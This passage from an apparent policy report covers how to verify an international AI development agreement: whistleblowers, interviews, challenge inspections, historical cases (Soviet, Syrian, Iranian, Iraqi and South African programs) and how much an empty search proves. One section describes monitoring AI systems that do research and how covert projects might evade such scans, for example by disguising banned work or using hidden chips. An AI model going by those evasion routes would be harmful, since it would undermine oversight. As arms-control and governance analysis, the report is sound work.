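Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of millions of people are relevant to frontier AI research, depending on who counts as relevant, and thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall figure. The low end comes from the draft treaty's estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at leading companies. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names credited on six major models, then allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. These counts are uncertain. For Llama 3, Scher and colleagues give 559 authors, while Baker and colleagues counted 529 contributors.

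Different violations also have different witnesses. Perhaps only the engineers and managers involved in a known training run could tell that a report about it was false. Builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers and accountants would also know about an undeclared data center, but few of them would appear on a list of AI researchers. A roster could therefore cover the research staff of high-risk organizations, while the whistleblower program stayed open to anyone.

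The verifier could compare successive rosters, as it does with chip counts, and ask about anyone missing. The draft treaty suggests monitoring the employment of people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. If a researcher leaves a declared company and appears at a university, the two employers' records match. If the researcher stops publishing and has no visible employer, the verifier can ask the home government for an explanation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb.

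Most unexplained departures would have innocent causes, such as illness, parental leave, retirement or a job at an unannounced start-up. Suppose a roster holds 10,000 people, a tenth of them leave each year, and the verifier cannot trace 5 percent of those who leave. That makes 50 unexplained departures a year among honest people. If a covert project recruited 20 others from the roster, the verifier would have 70 names and no obvious way to tell which 20 had joined the project. A group leaving one team in the same month would be more suspicious than the same number of scattered departures.

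Governments can also give researchers a reason to stay visible. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs and in touch with colleagues abroad. An AI agreement would put some researchers out of work, so paying them to do permitted research might make them less likely to join a covert project.

### How likely 500 people are to stay silent

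Suppose 500 people know about a covert project, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports within a year is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent

Over three years it is:

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78, or 78 percent

The result depends heavily on both assumptions, as the table shows.

| People who know | Yearly chance that each reports | Chance of a report within one year | Within three years |
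|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1 percent | 99 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| 500 | 0.1 percent | 39 percent | 78 percent |
| 500 | 0.01 percent | 5 percent | 14 percent |
| 50 | 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 14 percent |
| 20 | 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |

Whistleblowers are more useful against long projects than short ones. A project with 500 people would have only about a 4 percent chance of exposure during a month-long training run, but research programs usually last for years.

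Detection also depends on whether the verifier believes the reports it receives. If it could confirm only half of them, the chance of detecting a project involving 500 people would fall to 22 percent within one year and 53 percent within three.

People in a secret project also don't decide independently whether to report it, because they share the same employer, guards and fears. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that security is too tight for anyone to report, and that otherwise each person has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting per year. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a report within three years drops from 78 to 48 percent, and it could never exceed 50 percent however long the project ran.

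### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1975. The treaty banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government nevertheless expanded its weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on vaccines and medicines. The program employed tens of thousands of people.

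In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not determine which was true. The Soviet biological weapons program remained largely unconfirmed until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

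With a 0.1 percent yearly chance per person, this secret should not have lasted. If 30,000 people worked in the program, about 30 of them would have reported it every year, or 420 in the 14 years before Pasechnik defected. If his was the first report that settled the matter, the rate was closer to:

1 ÷ (30,000 people × 14 years) ≈ 0.0000024, or 0.00024 percent a year

This is about 1/400 of the rate in the example, and it would give a covert AI project with 500 people about a 1 percent chance of being exposed within ten years.

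A rate calculated from one defection is very uncertain, and this one is probably too low for people who understood what they were working on. If only a tenth of the Soviet staff understood their work, the rate among them was ten times higher, and a project with 500 such people would have about a 1 percent chance of exposure per year. Soviet scientists also had no verifier to go to, no promised reward and little freedom to travel. An AI agreement could provide a verifier and a reward, and many AI researchers have friends and former colleagues abroad. But a government that meant to cheat could control its staff almost as tightly as the Soviet Union did. For such a project, the Soviet record is a better guide than the 39 percent in the example, and a large staff does not guarantee that someone will talk.

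### Interviews and lie detectors

Interviews can reveal undeclared research even when no witness has decided to talk, because people who are hiding the same thing may contradict one another or be unable to explain work they supposedly did. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they inspect. Scher and Thiergart think interviews under an AI agreement could be under way in less than a year, in neutral places and with guarantees of safety. Accomplices who lie well could still avoid detection.

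The draft treaty lets officials from the witness's own country oversee interviews, to stop foreign interviewers from threatening or recruiting its citizens. But a witness is unlikely to accuse a government while its officials are in the room. Baker and colleagues suggest instead that the two sides agree on the questions in advance. Employees could then tell their government if an interviewer had asked for trade secrets, so officials would not have to listen in.

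A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in breathing, pulse and sweating, while someone answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency require the test for all their staff. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence in 2003 and concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that lie detection good enough to make interviews robust was still hypothetical.

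Part of the difficulty is that liars would be rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 researchers work on a covert project, and a test flags 80 percent of those who lie about it and 10 percent of those who tell the truth:

20 × 0.8 = 16 people who lied

9,980 × 0.1 = 998 people who told the truth

Fewer than 2 percent of the people flagged would be hiding anything. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, and suggests that governments sponsor research into better tests. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because a reliable lie detector would also help a government question dissidents. At the accuracy in this example, the test would put about a thousand honest researchers under suspicion to produce 16 real leads, which is hard to justify.

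### What the methods cost the people involved

Scher warns that governments could use some of these mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Monitoring software on work computers carries more of this risk than a whistleblower office, because it records everyone's activity, while the office mostly relies on people coming forward. Scher also mentions secure workplaces without personal devices, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for a secret project. Such measures could drive honest people out of permitted research, and a careless sting might tempt someone who would never otherwise have joined a secret project.

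The danger to sources is greatest in small projects. If only 20 people know a secret and the verifier asks about it, the government has 20 suspects. People in small teams therefore have more reason to stay silent, and the 0.1 percent assumed for them in the table may be too high. A verifier may also have to give the project more time by delaying an inspection until a witness and their family are safe, or until other evidence can support the same request.

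### When AI systems do the research

These methods become weaker as AI systems take over research. Under the earlier assumptions, if a covert project replaced all but 20 of its 500 staff with AI systems, its chance of exposure over three years would fall from 78 percent to 6 percent. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centers. But the project would no longer employ most of the researchers who could have explained what it was doing.

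AI systems are also easy to copy, and small ones can run on ordinary consumer hardware. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need computing power but no human experts. Hidden chips would then run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verifying limits on research, especially if such systems already exist when an agreement begins.

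Automating research could make monitoring easier at declared data centers. An AI system that designs an experiment leaves instructions, code and answers on its operator's computers, and a second program can scan them for banned research. Many AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses. Scher writes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, and cites *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, his 2025 paper with Mark. Researchers have rights to privacy and free speech that computer programs do not. Some objections remain, because people write many of the instructions, which may contain private or commercial information.

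Users might also disguise banned research as other work, and the scan covers only chips the verifier knows about. Running an AI system takes far fewer chips than training one, so Scher thinks the verifier would need to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident. Another option is to let declared chips run only approved models. But developers cannot yet reliably prove that a model is unable to do AI research, and similar controls on copying films and music have a poor record.

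Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse banned work and try to report it. A government could remove that training or never add it, but it would need people to do so, and those people could become witnesses.

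## Following up a discrepancy: questions, inspections and findings

Sales records, satellite images and witnesses can suggest that a declaration is wrong, but they rarely settle the matter. The verifier has to ask the inspected party to explain the discrepancy, then check the answer. Arms agreements set out steps for this, which start with a confidential question and can end at the UN Security Council.

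### From a private question to a formal finding

Most discrepancies are innocent, so verifiers usually raise them in private first, which lets officials correct a mistake without embarrassing their government. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must let a state explain an inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

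If the explanation is unconvincing, the agency asks for documents, then requests a visit, and then takes samples. If doubts remain, its director general reports to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The board, rather than the inspectors, votes on whether the evidence shows non-compliance, and it can report the state to the Security Council.

| Step | Who decides | What a violator gains from delay |
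|---|---|---|
| Private question | The verifier's staff | Early warning of what the verifier has noticed |
| Explanation | The inspected party | Time to settle on one account |
| Documents | The inspected party chooses what to hand over, and the verifier judges it | Older records become harder to find and check |
| Access to the site | The verifier asks, but the inspected party controls the gate | Equipment may be gone before anyone arrives |
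| Sampling | Inspectors choose the spots, and laboratories report | Traces weaken, and results can take months |
| Formal finding | A board or council of member states | The forbidden work may be finished |
| Referral | The same board, then the Security Council, where five states have a veto | Other crises take over the agenda |

Most of these steps protect an honest party, so a verifier can't skip them. But computation, unlike uranium, leaves no residue, so an AI agreement would need deadlines of days rather than the months the IAEA has sometimes waited.

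The last two steps depend on the type of agreement. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that writers on AI tend to mix two models. In the first, the IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear program is really civilian. In the second, an arms control treaty between rivals, each party judges for itself whether the other is complying. New START, for example, had a joint commission where the two governments could discuss complaints, but no board that could rule on them.

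### Complementary access and challenge inspection

The Additional Protocol calls its visits complementary access. The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. At a place the state never declared, the agency may take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the agency's requirements at a nearby location or by other means. The IAEA uses complementary access more than a hundred times in a typical year, so a request is not an accusation.

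Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection at any location in another party's territory, declared or not. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the convention. To stop an inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope, 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council would have to vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

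The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The two sides can negotiate over the perimeter, but the inspectors must be let inside within 108 hours of arriving in the country. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect, unless both sides agree to more. The final report is due within 30 days, and the council considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

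These limits can add up to 120 hours, or five days, between the notice and the inspectors' entry. In that time, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization could do about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. The vehicle log would make it harder to remove the chips unnoticed, but the chips could still keep running.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Diplomats and scholars usually give several reasons. A request is a grave public accusation, and the accused state may respond with one of its own. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because five days were enough to clear the building, the suspect looks innocent and the accuser can be accused of abusing the procedure. Governments can instead ask for clarification under the same article of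 the convention, which commits them to much less. After almost thirty years without a request, the first would look even more drastic.

An AI agreement could avoid some of this by giving each party a yearly quota of inspections that need no stated suspicion, as New START did. The parties would still argue over the size of the quota. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley recounts the dispute in an August 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, and argues that each number was a political judgment about how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

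### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria denied having chemical weapons until 2013. It joined the convention on 14 September of that year, three weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. Its first declaration disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a blog on the Middle East. The declaration also listed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. An international operation removed the declared chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them.

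An OPCW team then spent years trying to establish whether the declaration was complete. UN News (2025) reports that President Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying the inspectors. By May 2026, only seven of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised from 2014 onward had been settled, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

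Decisions from 2013 entitled the inspectors to immediate access to any place in Syria, which was a stronger right than a challenge inspection would have given them. But the government kept out one of the lead experts examining the declaration and the team that identified who had used chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024).

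The strongest evidence that Syria's declaration had omitted something came from the chemical attacks, nine of which investigators attributed to its armed forces. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, reasoned that a state can only use weapons it has, so Syria must have kept some back and had been in breach since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors can use this argument to prove that a declaration is incomplete without locating what was left out. The same reasoning would apply to a released AI model with no declared training run.

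In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the facilities behind three attacks in 2017. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021, more than seven years after it joined, the member states suspended its voting rights. AP (2026) notes that no member had received that penalty before.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors visit suspected sites from March 2025. Besides 26 declared locations, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that may have played a part in the program. Samples from barrels buried at one site contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples in January 2026 revealed a second. At a location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them to the OPCW, which suggests that finding a site is of limited use unless someone guards it afterwards. The Syrian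 army opened an investigation into the disappearance.

In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, of the types used in attacks in 2017 and 2013, according to its state news agency, SANA (2026). In June the government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration it had inherited. Inspectors confirmed these inventories, according to Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026). Syria regained its voting rights in July. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, which were unfilled, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

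The Syrian case is still open. Defence24's September analysis again counts 19 unresolved issues. According to SANA, in early November an OPCW team found more equipment that was probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons. By May 2026 Syria had taken inspectors to 32 suspected sites in about 14 months. At that rate, a hundred sites would take more than three and a half years, although Syria has shortened the list by reporting on 14 others itself. The foreign minister blames the slow pace on land mines, damaged buildings, and records that the old government hid or destroyed.

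A willing government can therefore take years to complete a declaration that an earlier, uncooperative government falsified. This is a reason to collect records early under an AI agreement, while the people who understand them can still explain them.

### Iran's undeclared locations

In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had stored nuclear equipment and material at another warehouse, in the Turquzabad district. Satellite images showed that containers left the site during 2018. Samples that IAEA inspectors took there in February 2019 contained particles of processed natural uranium, although Iran had declared no nuclear material at the site.

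The agency also had questions about three other places: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. In January 2020 it asked for complementary access to two of them under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying. Iran refused, arguing that it had no obligation to answer allegations from foreign intelligence services. The board called on Iran to cooperate in June, and inspectors visited both sites in August and September, about seven months after the request. They found uranium particles at both, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin years earlier.

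By early 2022, the agency had no further questions about Lavisan-Shian, one of the four locations. By mid-2023, it had none about Marivan, where Iran had offered a possible explanation for the particles. It still held that Iran had done undeclared work at both. Iran suggested that saboteurs could have contaminated the other two sites, but it could not support this to the agency's satisfaction. The board passed resolutions criticizing Iran in June and November of both 2022 and 2024, and in the last one it asked for a comprehensive report.

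The report, dated 31 May 2025, concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of a structured, undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the program at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018. The agency could not establish where the material or equipment went afterward.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The board based its finding on Iran's repeated failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities, so it did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. It did not refer Iran to the Security Council that day. In an earlier case against Iran, the board made its finding in September 2005 and the referral in February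 2006.

Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. By November 2025 the IAEA had been unable for five months to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had estimated at about 441 kilograms before the attacks. The questions about Varamin and Turquzabad were still unanswered at the start of 2026.

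The finding came six years and eight months after Netanyahu's speech. The samples were still useful because uranium had stayed on the ground at Varamin for more than 15 years. A verifier looking for AI chips could not wait nearly seven years for a finding.

### Tips from national intelligence

An international verifier has no spies, so it depends on governments for some of its best leads. Those governments have their own interests, and the accused state knows this. Iran, for example, dismissed the nuclear archive that Israel seized in 2018 as an Israeli forgery.

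The agency avoided this objection at Turquzabad by treating the tip as a reason to investigate. It compared the documents with its own information, examined satellite images and then took its own samples. When the board voted, its members could disagree about Israel's motives and still accept the particles as evidence. The same sequence would suit an AI agreement. If American intelligence named a building in China, a joint technical body would first look for a second source, such as an image or a power record, and would then question China using evidence it could show. It would base any finding on what inspectors saw themselves.

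Governments can also share a tip too late. The United States did not brief the IAEA on the Syrian reactor near Dair Alzour until April 2008, about a year after it obtained photographs from inside the reactor and seven months after Israel attacked it. The agency's director general publicly complained about the delay.

Intelligence can also flow from inspectors to governments, as UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid them. UNSCOM eavesdropped to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, and it relied on the United States and other countries to supply the equipment and interpret the results. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true. The Washington Post reported that American agents had hidden interception devices in UNSCOM's video monitoring system and used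 them to listen to Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

UNSCOM had left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never returned. Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving them nothing in exchange. Iraq had hidden weapons programs, but some of UNSCOM's inspectors had also worked for Iraq's enemies, which gave Iraq an excuse for obstruction that other governments found hard to dismiss.

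### Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem goes well beyond misconduct by inspectors. To be confident that a rival is complying, a state needs to see much of what the rival has, which can also show it where the rival is weak and what to bomb first. If the access needed to prove compliance would also endanger the inspected state, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides, and they go on arming even though an agreement would be cheaper. Their cases include Iraq after the Gulf War.

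According to War on the Rocks, the conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst when satellites are not enough and when forbidden and permitted work share a building. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize from above. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and inspectors who check it will see the rest of the factory too. AI data centers lie between the two. The buildings are visible, but a single cluster might serve research, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the army. An inspector who checked for a banned training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

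Daley's answer is a requirement he calls "filterability". Evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else at the site, and the inspected party must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. It is not enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they see. Daley adds that it is still conjecture whether anyone can meet this requirement against a determined state.

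Managed access is the established way to protect secrets during an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether the listed substances are present. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The Additional Protocol has a similar provision for commercial and security secrets, provided the IAEA can still do its job. Managed access works well for documents and equipment that can be removed or covered. It does less to protect what an inspector can deduce from the size of the cooling plant, and the host cannot check what an inspector remembers.

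Confidential computing, one of the options Baker and colleagues studied, would do the filtering inside the chip. The chip keeps data encrypted while processing them and signs a statement about which program it ran. The verifier receives this statement, while the owner keeps the model and the data. This comes closer to Daley's requirement because the two sides can agree in advance on exactly what information leaves the building.

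But the verifier and the owner both have to trust the chip. A Chinese ministry, for example, would hesitate to rely on security features designed in California. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems and say that insecure chips may have to be replaced. The method also doesn't help with a suspicious building, because hidden chips would send no statements.

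Even if each brief report is perfectly filtered, a series of them could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how often its chips fail, and a government could combine the reports with satellite images and job advertisements. War on the Rocks points out that future AI systems may extract more from stored data than anyone can today. The verifier could delete its data after each check, but it would then have no records to consult if a discrepancy appeared later. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the records in a vault that opens only with both sides' keys.

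### A warehouse with an unexplained load of 10 megawatts

Suppose an agreement requires parties to declare any cluster with more than 16 H100s. A power company's records show a constant load of 10 megawatts at a building registered as a storage depot. That load could power about 10,000 H100s, and the site does not appear in any declaration.

The verifier privately asks the government what the building is for. After a week the government replies that the owner mines bitcoin. This is plausible because mining draws steady power, and mining machines cannot train AI models. A typical machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so the building should hold roughly 2,800. The verifier asks for invoices, delivery papers and the power contract, which arrive two weeks later. Some of the delivery papers are missing, so the verifier requests a visit and gets in after another five days.

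That makes 26 days. If the building held 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilization, they could have done about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, nine times the level above which the draft treaty bans training. The agreement could reduce the damage by requiring a disputed site to log its vehicles from the first day and to shut down while the parties arrange a visit. In a five-day shutdown, an honest miner would lose about 1.2 million kilowatt-hours of mining. If mining earns ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $120,000, which the verifier could reimburse.

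Since the rule concerns the number of chips, inspectors can leave most of the owner's secrets alone.

| What inspectors need to see | What the owner can withhold |
|---|---|
| Every room, including any behind locked doors | Papers, screens and whiteboards in those rooms |
| The electrical supply, and enough meter readings to account for 10 megawatts | Prices and other terms of the power contract |
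| The type of machine on each rack, and the inside of machines chosen at random | Software, settings and stored data |
| Model and serial numbers of any AI chips | Customers' names and the contents of their work, at least at first |
| Delivery dates of the machines | What the owner paid, and its earnings |
| Every data cable that leaves the building | The traffic on those cables |

A building of this size might have about 2,000 square meters of floor space, so inspectors could walk down every aisle in an hour or two. They would open machines only to confirm that the contents match the label. If a tenth of the building's power went to AI servers in disguised cases, containing about 1,000 H100s in total, checking 29 equal-sized electrical circuits at random would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these servers. Twenty-four H100s would also break the rule, but they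 would use only about 0.24 percent of the power, so a small sample could easily miss them.

The visit could end in several ways:

| Result | What it establishes | Is the case closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Only mining machines, which account for the load and arrived before the question | No covered cluster at the site | Yes |
| Only mining machines, which arrived after the question | Nothing about the earlier load | No |
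| AI chips that the register lists at another address | A move without notice | Yes, once the party corrects the register and documents where the chips have been |
| More than 16 H100s on no register | A failure to declare | The breach is proven, but what the chips did remains open |
| An empty hall with heavy cables | Somebody removed a large load | No |
| Access refused, or one room closed | A procedural breach | No |

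Old electricity meter readings could help with the second and fifth results. Readings taken every few seconds might distinguish the steady load of mining machines from the swings of a large training run, but a monthly bill would not. The verifier could also check the chip ledger for missing chips that might have been at the site, and interview the technicians and truck drivers.

### When the evidence stays ambiguous

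Some discrepancies will stay unresolved. One response is to check the same question against a different kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so a doubtful power reading can lead to interviews or a check of network traffic. Some verification tools can also enforce an agreement, for example by shutting chips down. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, so that an accuser could not disable a rival's data center because of one odd reading. However, a violator's allies might use this requirement to block a justified response.

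Scher and colleagues put more weight on each side's own judgment. Their agreement aims to let parties verify compliance to their own satisfaction, and it explicitly supports independent efforts by the United States and China. They list challenge inspections as one way to locate chips. An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only members at first are those two countries, so that it can act quickly, but one of them would be the accused in the most important disputes.

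The two proposals suit different strengths of evidence. Finding ten thousand unregistered chips in a hall would justify a quick decision by the other side, but finding an empty hall would call for more inquiry first. War on the Rocks recommends that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, which is easier before any party has been accused.

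A verifier also needs a finding between "compliant" and "in breach". The OPCW made one when it said that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. Such a finding lets the verifier claim no more than the evidence supports, while still leaving the inspected party with something to disprove. For the empty hall, the finding could require the party to account for the missing load by a fixed date and to accept short-notice inspections at its other large sites until it did.

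## Judging how sure one can be, and whether cheating is deterred

A verifier may count chips, study satellite images and interview staff for a year without finding a covert project. It then has to judge how likely it is that one exists anyway. Governments have to decide whether they can accept that risk, and their decision depends partly on whether a rival would expect to gain by cheating.

### What an empty search is worth

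Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a party runs a covert project. It carries out a search that would find such a project 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 parties in this position, 200 would have a covert project. The search would find 160 of these and miss 40. It would also find nothing at the 800 honest parties, so 40 of the 840 empty searches would have missed a project:

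40 ÷ 840 ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percent

A weaker search, which finds a covert project only 30 percent of the time, would miss 140 of the 200:

140 ÷ 940 ≈ 0.149, or about 15 percent

In general, if the chance of a covert project was q before the search, and the search would find one with probability d, the chance after an empty search is:

q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

If there was any suspicion to begin with, this reaches zero only when d is 100 percent.

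| Chance of a covert project before the search | After an empty search that finds 30 percent of projects | After one that finds 80 percent | After one that finds 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.6 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 20 percent | 15 percent | 4.8 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 50 percent | 41 percent | 17 percent | 4.8 percent |

Two governments can accept the same inspection report and still disagree about whether a country is cheating, because they started with different suspicions. If a search that would detect 80 percent of secret projects finds nothing, a government that first put the chance of cheating at 5 percent would lower its estimate to about 1 percent, while one that started at 50 percent would still see a one-in-six chance. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more inspections.

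The value of d is the hardest to estimate. A verifier can test its methods on data centers it already knows about, but nobody has tried to hide those, so the resulting estimate will be too high. The value also depends on the size of the project, since a search that would almost certainly find 100,000 chips might easily miss 1,000. A useful report would therefore give a separate estimate for each project size.

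Repeating a search helps only if the new search could catch what the first one missed. Five independent checks that each detect 30 percent of hidden projects would, if they all found nothing, lower the estimated probability of such a project from 20 percent to 4 percent. If the checks had the same average detection rate but a 50 percent chance of all failing together, the probability would fall only to 11 percent.

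### South Africa's uranium

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after enriching uranium for more than a decade without full international safeguards, and submitted its initial report in October. The IAEA's members had asked the agency to check that the inventory was complete. The government offered inspectors access to any place they had reason to see, declared or not, and gave them operating records from the plant that had made its highly enriched uranium.

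Inspectors could compare those records with the physics of enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. An enrichment plant concentrates this isotope in one part of the uranium but cannot create more of it, so:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the waste

If a plant had secretly made extra highly enriched uranium, some uranium-235 would be missing from the declared product and waste. But calculating the missing amount is sensitive to small errors. At an imaginary plant with 250 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured share of uranium-235 would equal 25 kilograms, the quantity the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The inspectors therefore also needed the records to reconstruct how the plant had run. Three IAEA officials, Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, wrote in the agency's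 bulletin in 1995 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared.

In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Six months later President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The finding still held, because the inventory already included the uranium from the weapons, although the government had not told the inspectors what the uranium had been used for.

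The agency then studied the dismantling records, visited the former weapons sites and watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. In 1993 it again found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. This was strong evidence because inspectors with such records and access would probably have noticed a large omission. Even so, the agency did not claim to have proved that the inventory was complete.

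### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons, mostly in the summer of 1991, and kept poor records of doing so. When inspectors returned in November 2002, after four years away, they asked for evidence that the weapons were gone, and Iraq could provide little.

An Iraqi air force document revealed one of the largest gaps. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the document listed only 13,000. Hans Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that the missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. On 14 February he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", although he could not rule it out.

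The American and British governments were much more certain. On 5 February US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the council that Iraq had a stockpile of between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent, which he called a conservative estimate. The inspectors had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites by the time they left in March, and had found no such stockpile. The United States and its allies invaded that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which they set up to search the occupied country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found only some munitions from before then.

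The gaps in Iraq's records were real, but they were weak evidence of hidden weapons because an Iraq without weapons would probably have had gaps too. Suppose such gaps would appear 90 percent of the time if Iraq had kept its weapons, and 60 percent of the time if it had destroyed them without proper records. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that Iraq had kept its weapons should have raised that estimate only to 60 percent. If inspections would have found an existing stockpile 70 percent of the time, finding nothing should then have lowered the estimate to 31 percent.

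Someone who started at 90 percent would still have been at 80 percent after the same evidence, so a sincere official could have remained convinced. But some officials went further and treated the empty searches as a sign of how well Iraq hid its weapons. That reasoning is always wrong, because if finding weapons would have made their existence more likely, failing to find them must make it at least slightly less likely.

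According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt, since he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. A party to an AI agreement might likewise be slow to clear up a discrepancy because it wants a rival to overestimate its abilities.

A government that treated every untraced AI chip as part of a secret data center would be repeating the mistake about Iraq's bombs.

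### How the IAEA words its conclusions

The IAEA has to draw a conclusion every year from searches that find nothing. Its strongest finding, which it calls the broader conclusion, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". According to a table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, the IAEA must have seen no indication that a state diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared material or activities.

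The agency reached this conclusion for 75 states in 2024 and 75 in 2025. The 2025 figures come from the Egyptian news site El Balad, which reports that the agency applied safeguards in 190 states that year and made nearly 3,000 verification visits. Of those states, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all their nuclear material. The table leaves out Iran, which the agency treated separately.

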